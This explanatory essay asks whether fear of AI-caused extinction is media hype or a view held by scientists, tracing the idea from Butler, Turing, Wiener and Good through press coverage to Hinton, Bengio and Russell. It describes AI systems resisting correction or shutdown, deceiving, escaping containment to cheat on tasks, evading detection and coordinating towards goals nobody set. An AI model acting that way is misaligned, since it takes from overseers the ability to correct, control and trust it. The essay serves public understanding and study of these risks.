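# Is fear of human extinction from AI media hype, or a view held by leading scientists?

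## What is being disputed?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Some researchers consider it one of the gravest dangers of the century. Critics say the fear is largely hype, and that journalists, AI companies or funded campaigners have given it more prominence than the science supports. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models, warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone.

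People on both sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same words for different outcomes and partly because "it's hype" can mean several things.

### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) applies the term to anything that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of a good future. Human extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. In the others, humanity survives but stagnates for good, develops in a way that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches a promising position and then ruins it. Writers on AI also speak of disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them.

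Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, requires only that the system can do most economically valuable work. Forecasts depend on the definition. In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. One proposed path to it is recursive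 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same faster.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those intentions. A "goal" here is an outcome the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from a slower, passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

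P(doom) is slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote such a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say "10 per cent" may therefore be predicting quite different things. Nobody measures this probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such estimates himself, told CNN that anybody who gives one is "just making a wild guess".

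### The argument behind the worry

Worried researchers generally argue that the danger begins with how modern AI systems are trained. Developers reward some outputs and penalise others instead of writing in goals line by line, so a system may end up with goals they did not intend. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents others from changing its aims, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction. If such systems became better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and research, they could anticipate and evade attempts to stop them. People would then lose control permanently, and might die out if the systems removed them as an obstacle or took the resources they need to survive.

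Small, harmless examples of the first step already exist. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was right, but the agent had generalised wrongly from it, learning to go to that place instead of to get the coin. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) describes an agent that developers rewarded for points in a computer race. The agent went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing, because the reward itself was a poor measure of what the developers wanted.

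The later steps are more speculative. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks people's arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes a version of the argument to 12 speakers. One step in that chain is that most possible goals leave no place for humans. Even if that is true, it does not settle the matter, because training pushes systems towards behaviour that people approve of rather than picking goals at random. The main question is how far this effect carries over to systems much more capable than the ones developers can test.

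According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Some people who find the scenario implausible expect that AI will never develop these capabilities, while others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not capable enough. Axios repeated that judgement in its report on the September warnings, but also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

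Misuse is the second route to catastrophe, and it doesn't require a misaligned system. A person or group could use a capable and perfectly obedient AI to engineer a pathogen or attack the infrastructure a society depends on. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the better a system follows human wishes, the more power it gives to the people who direct it, including any who want to subjugate everyone else. Someone can therefore fear catastrophe from AI while thinking that the story of machines escaping control is nonsense.

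### Three versions of the media-hype claim

The mildest version of the hype charge is that journalists like a frightening story and pass on alarming predictions without testing them. Referring to the percentages that followed the September warnings, the freelance author Ioan Marc Jones writes, "Journalists parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence" (Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*). This criticism of the press could be entirely fair even if every leading scientist in the field were worried.

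A second version blames the companies. It holds that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that customers and investors are paying for power. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour adds that the warnings imply a need for unprecedented investment and distract from damage AI is already doing.

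Critics of the companies do not all claim the same thing, though. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to, but grants that the risks can also be real. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the threat a story that the AI industry has imposed. Ball's claim is easier to check, since it would be weaker if people outside the industry had been telling the same story before the industry had anything to sell.

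The third version is that advocacy groups push the extinction story to win drastic restrictions on AI, and that wealthy donors fund them, particularly donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* criticizes scare tactics "meant to terrify the public and policymakers" into curbing technological progress. That is an objection to rhetoric. The claim about money is separate, and supporting it requires records of grants and spending. Even those records wouldn't show that funding changed what the groups say, because donors may pay people to say what they already believed.

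The three versions can all be true, and critics often combine them, though the motives they involve can conflict. A company that wants to sell its models as powerful has little reason to welcome a campaign to restrict them, so evidence that campaigners spread the story is not evidence that companies did.

### Four questions that run together

"Is it hype?" bundles at least four questions, and an answer to one of them rarely answers another.

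Part of the dispute is about where the worry came from, and accounts differ in emphasis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, describe existential risk from AI as a concern once confined to science fiction that now shapes debate in technology, politics and the media. Bengio and colleagues trace it to foundational figures in computing. Readers can judge how much truth there is in each account from dated documents that show who wrote about machines taking control, when, and what they stood to gain. Counts of newspaper articles cannot settle the question, because they show when a subject became popular but little about who thought of it.

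Signed statements, interviews and surveys can show who holds the worry now. A list of signatures shows that certain people endorse a certain sentence, but not how many of their colleagues would refuse to sign, so surveys of the whole field are needed as well. What a survey shows depends a lot on whom the researchers asked, how many answered, and whether the question was about extinction alone or extinction together with disempowerment.

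Sincerity is harder to establish because the evidence about motives is indirect. Useful evidence includes whether people said the same thing before they had a financial interest in it, whether they say it in private, whether they have given up money or position over it, and whether people with no stake in the companies agree with them. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off much of the September coverage, said the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be heartfelt and still help to sell shares, which seems right. Commercial benefit is a reason to look harder at what company staff say, but it does not show that they are lying.

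People also dispute whether the fear is justified. The relevant evidence is technical and concerns how reliably training produces the intended goals, whether systems resist correction in tests, how fast capabilities are growing, and whether safeguards keep up. The origin of an idea and the motives of its supporters can't replace this evidence, because science fiction writers sometimes anticipate real dangers and honest experts are sometimes wrong.

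The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI's powers, separates the question of who holds the worry from whether it is correct. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a response to Coxon's television appearances, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction as fantasy and faults the media for failing to separate what Coxon knows from what Coxon is speculating about. He also defends Coxon against personal attacks, and accepts that someone who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic can testify to what many people there think.

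### How far expert opinion counts

If many leading scientists do fear extinction, how much should that change other people's minds? An expert's opinion is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert would be less likely to hold it if the claim were false. Anyone can check this for weather forecasters by taking all the days on which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain and counting how often it rained.

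Nobody can build a track record in forecasting human extinction. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no track record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not arrived. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and its not happening hardly separates good forecasters from bad ones. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, a reader might begin by trusting them equally. If humanity survives the ten years, the first researcher will have given that outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent, so the reader should then favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

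In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether people who predict the near future well share a view of the distant future. It brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results don't suggest that either the worried or the unworried are better forecasters. The sample is small, however, and only some of the questions were about AI. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent probability, and domain experts 8.6 per cent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical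 Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so.

Another question is whether expertise in AI extends to judging its risks. Someone can be skilled at building AI systems without being skilled at forecasting or knowing the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety (here, work on catastrophic risk), and that those least familiar with the ideas were also the least concerned. Worried researchers may conclude that their colleagues are unconcerned because they have not read the arguments. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read them, and the correlation does not show which explanation is right.

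Researchers who train and test AI systems get constant feedback on the early steps of the argument for extinction risk, such as how often training goes wrong and how easily a model evades a monitor, so their opinions on those steps deserve a good deal of weight. Their opinions deserve less weight on the final steps, from a system that resists correction to the death of everyone, because nobody has any feedback on those. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk, which is what one would expect if the data don't settle the final steps.

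Weak support for an estimate of the risk does not show that the risk is low. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a very low probability, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. For example, an argument might put the risk at one in a million but have a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the risk would be one in a hundred given such a flaw, the total is about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty, because the arguments for them can also be flawed.

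## Who first raised the worry, scientists or the press?

Essayists and playwrights imagined machines displacing humanity before any scientist argued that it might happen. Scientists took up the idea around 1950, soon after the first electronic computers began running, and newspapers have reported it on and off ever since. Critics who say that the scientists inherited a story are right about the order of events, but the scientists added an explanation of how a machine with no malice could displace humanity.

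### The story they inherited

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection, and that machines were improving far faster than any animal. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

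Butler expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because the machines would depend on people to fuel, mend and reproduce them. Writers on AI would now call this disempowerment rather than extinction. He ended with a call to destroy every machine, though his joking tone makes it hard to tell how much of the letter he meant.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek depicted human extinction in *R.U.R.*, a play from the early 1920s that introduced the word "robot". A factory mass-produces artificial workers, who revolt and kill every human but one. They rebel after a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people, so the danger in the play comes from humanlike resentment. Many people probably still picture a revolt like this when they hear that AI could kill everyone.

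### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, raised the subject in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the better-known passage, in which Turing said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep it in its place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which he said troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought that machines, if they overtook humanity at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

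Turing went further in the other talk. He said thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the talk among the earliest arguments about AI risk. Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings, dismissed the passages as "comic-strip stuff", while others see a serious point behind the irony. Turing said very little about how a takeover would happen, so the talks are better evidence that he had the idea than that he had worked it out.

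Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, did work out how people could lose control of a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal Science, started from a checkers program at IBM. The program adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had written it. Wiener inferred that the designer of a learning machine loses track of why it acts as it does. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an off switch is useful only if the operators know in time that they need to use it.

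The other half of Wiener's argument concerns goals. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He then imagined a military machine that has learned from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The racing agent that circled for points without finishing the race is a small modern example of the same failure.

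Unlike Čapek's story, Wiener's argument does not require a machine to resent anybody. That also weakens the best-known reply to it, which Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published in Science four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them. But the bottle factory has no will either, and Wiener worried about what follows when a machine derives its own steps from a badly stated aim. Samuel's argument was stronger for the computers of the day, because programmers then had to spell out in detail how a machine should proceed, whereas modern training takes over much of that work.

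The third scientist, the statistician I. J. Good, had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, Good said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. That is an explicit statement of extinction risk, by a scientist, more than sixty years ago. The fuller version of the argument appeared in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs as follows:

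1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
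5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because a series of improvements need not amount to an explosion. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after fifty rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times better than the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each round, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to Good and states the assumption it needs, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good took something like this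 for granted, but people still disagree about whether it is true.

Good was also not consistently pessimistic. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was even more optimistic. He expected machines to transform medicine and science, wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1998 he had changed his mind. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports an autobiographical note from that year in which Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping a takeover by machines.

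These three scientists did not raise the worry independently. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had talked about intelligent machines with Turing during the war. Good also remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He influenced science fiction in turn, when the director Stanley Kubrick hired him as a consultant on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features the murderous computer HAL.

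### How typical were they?

Most of their colleagues did not share the worry. Good recalled in 1962 that when Turing first wrote about thinking machines, most scientists denied that such machines were feasible. Researchers who thought they were feasible were often enthusiastic. In the Fortune magazine feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) describes Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, as optimists. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten. Burck does not report that either man feared the result. Samuel, whom Burck also interviewed, conceded that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

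The clearest record of the field's opinion before modern AI comes from a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. The panel considered the technology's long-term future, including the possible loss of human control. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Members who looked at these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term problems.

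More than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, the chairs of a panel of leading AI researchers wrote that popular novels and films had fuelled the fear of intelligent machines. This was a mild form of the claim that the fear is media hype.

The panel was not uniformly dismissive, however. Members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion. They also took misuse seriously, and imagined malware that could learn about its victims and attack them covertly.

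It is unclear how much the panel's verdict should count today. Horvitz and Selman chose the members for their standing as researchers, not as a representative sample, and the interim report gives no vote count. According to the report, AI scientists also found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing, and scepticism that rests partly on slow progress should weaken when progress speeds up. Still, the panel is evidence against the claim that AI scientists have always feared their creation, and I know of nothing from the period on the other side with comparable standing.

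### From the margins to the newspapers

The people who kept the argument going in the 2000s mostly worked outside university computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first hoping to bring about superintelligence sooner. He soon came to think that it would be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Much of his later work examined the assumption behind Good's fourth step by considering what returns an AI system would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single system could race far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competing projects, which would prevent this.

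Bostrom brought these arguments to a much larger audience with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. One of its most influential points is that good behavior in tests is poor evidence of good behavior later. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while it is weak and people can still switch it off, and it may stop once they can't. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, traced the theme from the golems of the Talmud through Isaac Asimov and said that philosophers now "have their turn."

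Well-known scientists also raised the worry in 2014. That May, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in The Independent, a British newspaper. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history, and they repeated Good's argument about machines that improve their own design. Of the four, Russell is the most important as evidence about expert opinion in AI, because he worked in the field at Berkeley and co-wrote its standard textbook.

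In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, organised an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz and Selman. They called for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful, and on ensuring that the systems do what people want. The letter does not mention extinction. Someone who thought machines would never take over could sign it, and the two panel chairs could do so without contradicting their 2009 report, which had called for similar research. The letter shows that safety research had become respectable among AI scientists, but it reveals very little about how many of them feared a catastrophe. Letters from 2023 onward used much stronger language.

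Between 2015 and 2022, the subject also became part of ordinary machine-learning research. In 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treated accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase as technical problems that people could study on existing systems. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed redesigning AI around Wiener's point about purposes, so that machines remain uncertain about what people want and have a reason to let people correct them.

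### What the press did

These dates show that the press did not invent the worry, which was in a scientific journal by 1960. Ball's claim that the AI industry imposed the story is also a poor explanation of its origin, because DeepMind and OpenAI, the first of today's large companies to aim at AGI, were founded in 2010 and 2015. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In 1960 the computer industry's best-known voice on the subject was Samuel, who worked for IBM and said there was nothing to fear. Companies may still have found the story useful later.

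The critics have a better case that the press made the worry prominent than that the press raised it first. Journalists were interested from the start. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked Wiener whether computers would someday get the upper hand. His answer was more qualified than that headline. He said the danger was real but was "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning that people did not bother to understand what machines could and could not do.

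The press did not always push the story, though. The New York Times invited Wiener to write about his views in 1949, but his essay, *The Machine Age*, stayed unpublished until a scholar found it in an archive in 2012. In Fortune, Burck gave Samuel's rebuttal several paragraphs and wrote that the danger columnists saw in computers was unemployment. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places Wiener's article in a decade of anxiety about automation and nuclear weapons, with films such as *Colossus*, in which a computer takes over the world. Readers therefore had reasons to be nervous about machines apart from what newspapers printed.

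The coverage of the AAAI panel is the clearest case of exaggeration. The New York Times reported on the panel in July 2009 under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, with a photograph of a robot captioned "Servant now, master later?" But according to the story itself, the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Someone who read only the headline would have believed nearly the opposite of the panel's main finding.

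Six years later the same newspaper erred in the other direction. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) described Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as alarmed about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race", and countered that real robots were still clumsy. That is a poor answer to Wiener, whose bottle factory is neither self-aware nor out to harm anyone. Whether they reassured or frightened their readers, journalists were often writing about Čapek's robots, although scientists had moved on from them in 1960.

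## Which leading scientists warn of extinction, and what do they say?

The best-known scientists who warn of extinction from AI helped to build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal made their names with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, long before either said much about catastrophe. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is misplaced.

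### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton worked on neural networks for decades when few others thought them promising. "Everybody else said this was a ridiculous thing to study", he recalls in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the banquet for his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. That history is a good reason to hear out his unpopular opinions, though it may also have made him too quick to trust them.

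Hinton resigned from Google in spring 2023 after more than ten years there. He told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company (Fortune, 2023). His resignation is some evidence that he is sincere, but he was 75 and gave his age as another reason for leaving, so he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have.

Hinton had only recently changed his mind. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to doing so, according to Fortune. He switched because of how digital systems learn. Thousands of copies of the same network can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy knows what any of them has learned. People can only pass on knowledge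 slowly, through speech and writing. Hinton had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but he began to suspect that they already had the better way of learning.

That is a reason to expect machines to surpass people, but not to harm them. To explain why they might do harm, Hinton relies on a version of Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI system told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the simplest way is to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better and did not intend it to kill them.

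More intelligence would therefore help with this mistake, as Hinton accepts, but he thinks the danger would remain because a system can understand what people want and still care more about its task. It would then have reasons to pursue what he calls subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining control. Hinton says that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". In that case humanity would lose power but survive, so his argument supports disempowerment more directly than extinction.

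Hinton used to put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years (Irish Examiner, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon's warning and put the odds of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Ball reports that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he applied the same words to a flat 10 per cent.

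Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers thirty years and Hubinger's of over 10 per cent covers ten, though headlines tend to conflate them. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's figure would come to roughly 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten years, and Hubinger's to over 27 per cent over thirty. Hinton would therefore have raised his estimate considerably if he had adopted Hubinger's, but he only declined to call it unreasonable. His remark to CNN, quoted by Axios, that such numbers are wild guesses also applies to his own. He appears to think that extinction is a serious possibility, but that nobody can estimate its probability to within a factor of two or three.

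Hinton has been wrong about AI before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions, and Hinton answered in October 2026 that humans are creating "alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The radiology forecast is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, but it has less bearing on his claims about what a superhuman system would do. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers use, also has a much larger financial interest in the dispute than Hinton does.

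His proposals are more moderate than his estimates. After a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. He also expects AI to bring great benefits, including in medicine, and compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than brakes.

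### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is the most cited living scientist in any field, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Citations measure influence on other researchers, not skill at predicting catastrophes, but they do show that he didn't need to warn of extinction to get noticed.

In an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) explains how he changed his mind. For years, he writes, he played down colleagues' arguments that AI was unsafe, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody would find a fix in time. He now calls this "motivated reasoning", saying that he loved his work and could not face the thought that it might do harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control the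 systems it was heading towards.

By Bengio's account, his career gave him reasons to dismiss the danger, which is the opposite of the incentive to exaggerate it in the media-hype claim. His account may not be fully reliable, since people can misremember how they changed their minds and often describe their old opinions unkindly.

Bengio's reasons resemble Hinton's, but he puts more weight on the recent behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In a February interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year, when researchers began to see early signs of deception and cheating. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with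 extinction within ten years.

A series of incidents followed, including one in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents matter because developers did not stage them to demonstrate danger. They support the early steps of the argument for extinction risk, although the agents were still far from being able to kill everyone.

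Since 2025 Bengio has run LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Most companies are developing agents that pursue goals, but LawZero is trying to build a system that has no goals and only makes predictions. When an AI agent proposed an action, LawZero's system would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and a safeguard would block it if the estimate was too high. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has published a formal safety case for such a system.

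If researchers can make it work, the design would avoid Hinton's problem of subgoals, because a system without goals has no use for control. But a predictor can only restrain the agents that somebody has connected to it, and a developer who wanted a more powerful agent could build a good predictor into it.

LawZero gives Bengio an interest in the warning. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). If company revenue counts against the companies' warnings, this funding should count against his. But Bengio changed his mind more than two years before LawZero existed, and he isn't helping the companies sell anything. In his open letter, he urges employees who put safety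 first to leave the companies, and accuses the chief executives of talking about the risk while doing too little about it.

### Stuart Russell and the researchers in China

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, warned about superintelligence with Hawking in 2014, years before ChatGPT. Like Wiener, he thinks it is dangerous to give a capable machine a fixed objective that may be wrong.

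In a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out why his remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want, might leave people in control. Suppose a robot calculates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10 points. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 2 points. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. But if it waits and lets an owner who knows whether the plan is good decide whether to switch it off, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, and the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its owner able to switch it off.

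The benefit disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good. It then gains nothing by waiting, and if there is any chance that the owner will make a mistake, it does better by keeping the owner from the switch. This is the case behind Russell's fear of losing control. The result depends on the owner being fairly rational, and we don't yet know whether modern systems can be trained to have this kind of uncertainty. But it shows that resistance to shutdown can follow from ordinary decision theory, without assuming malice or a survival instinct.

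Two prominent Chinese scientists have signed similar warnings. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the internet company Baidu. In 2024 both joined Hinton, Bengio, Russell and twenty others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in the journal Science. They warned that unchecked progress in AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", and called for measures including that companies and governments devote a fixed share of their research budgets to safety. Earlier that year Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell signed a statement in Beijing proposing red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

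Yao and Zhang have no obvious reason to help American companies raise their share prices, which weakens the claim that those companies invented the fear for that purpose. But most Chinese researchers have never signed anything of the kind, so these signatures are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, but his reputation rests largely on safety research, so worrying about AI is part of his profession. He used to be one of the field's optimists, and expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that he was joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee that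 week, which gives him a tie to one of the companies.

### Three public statements

Many other scientists have expressed their concern only by signing statements. The three best known differ a good deal in what they call for and how much they say about extinction.

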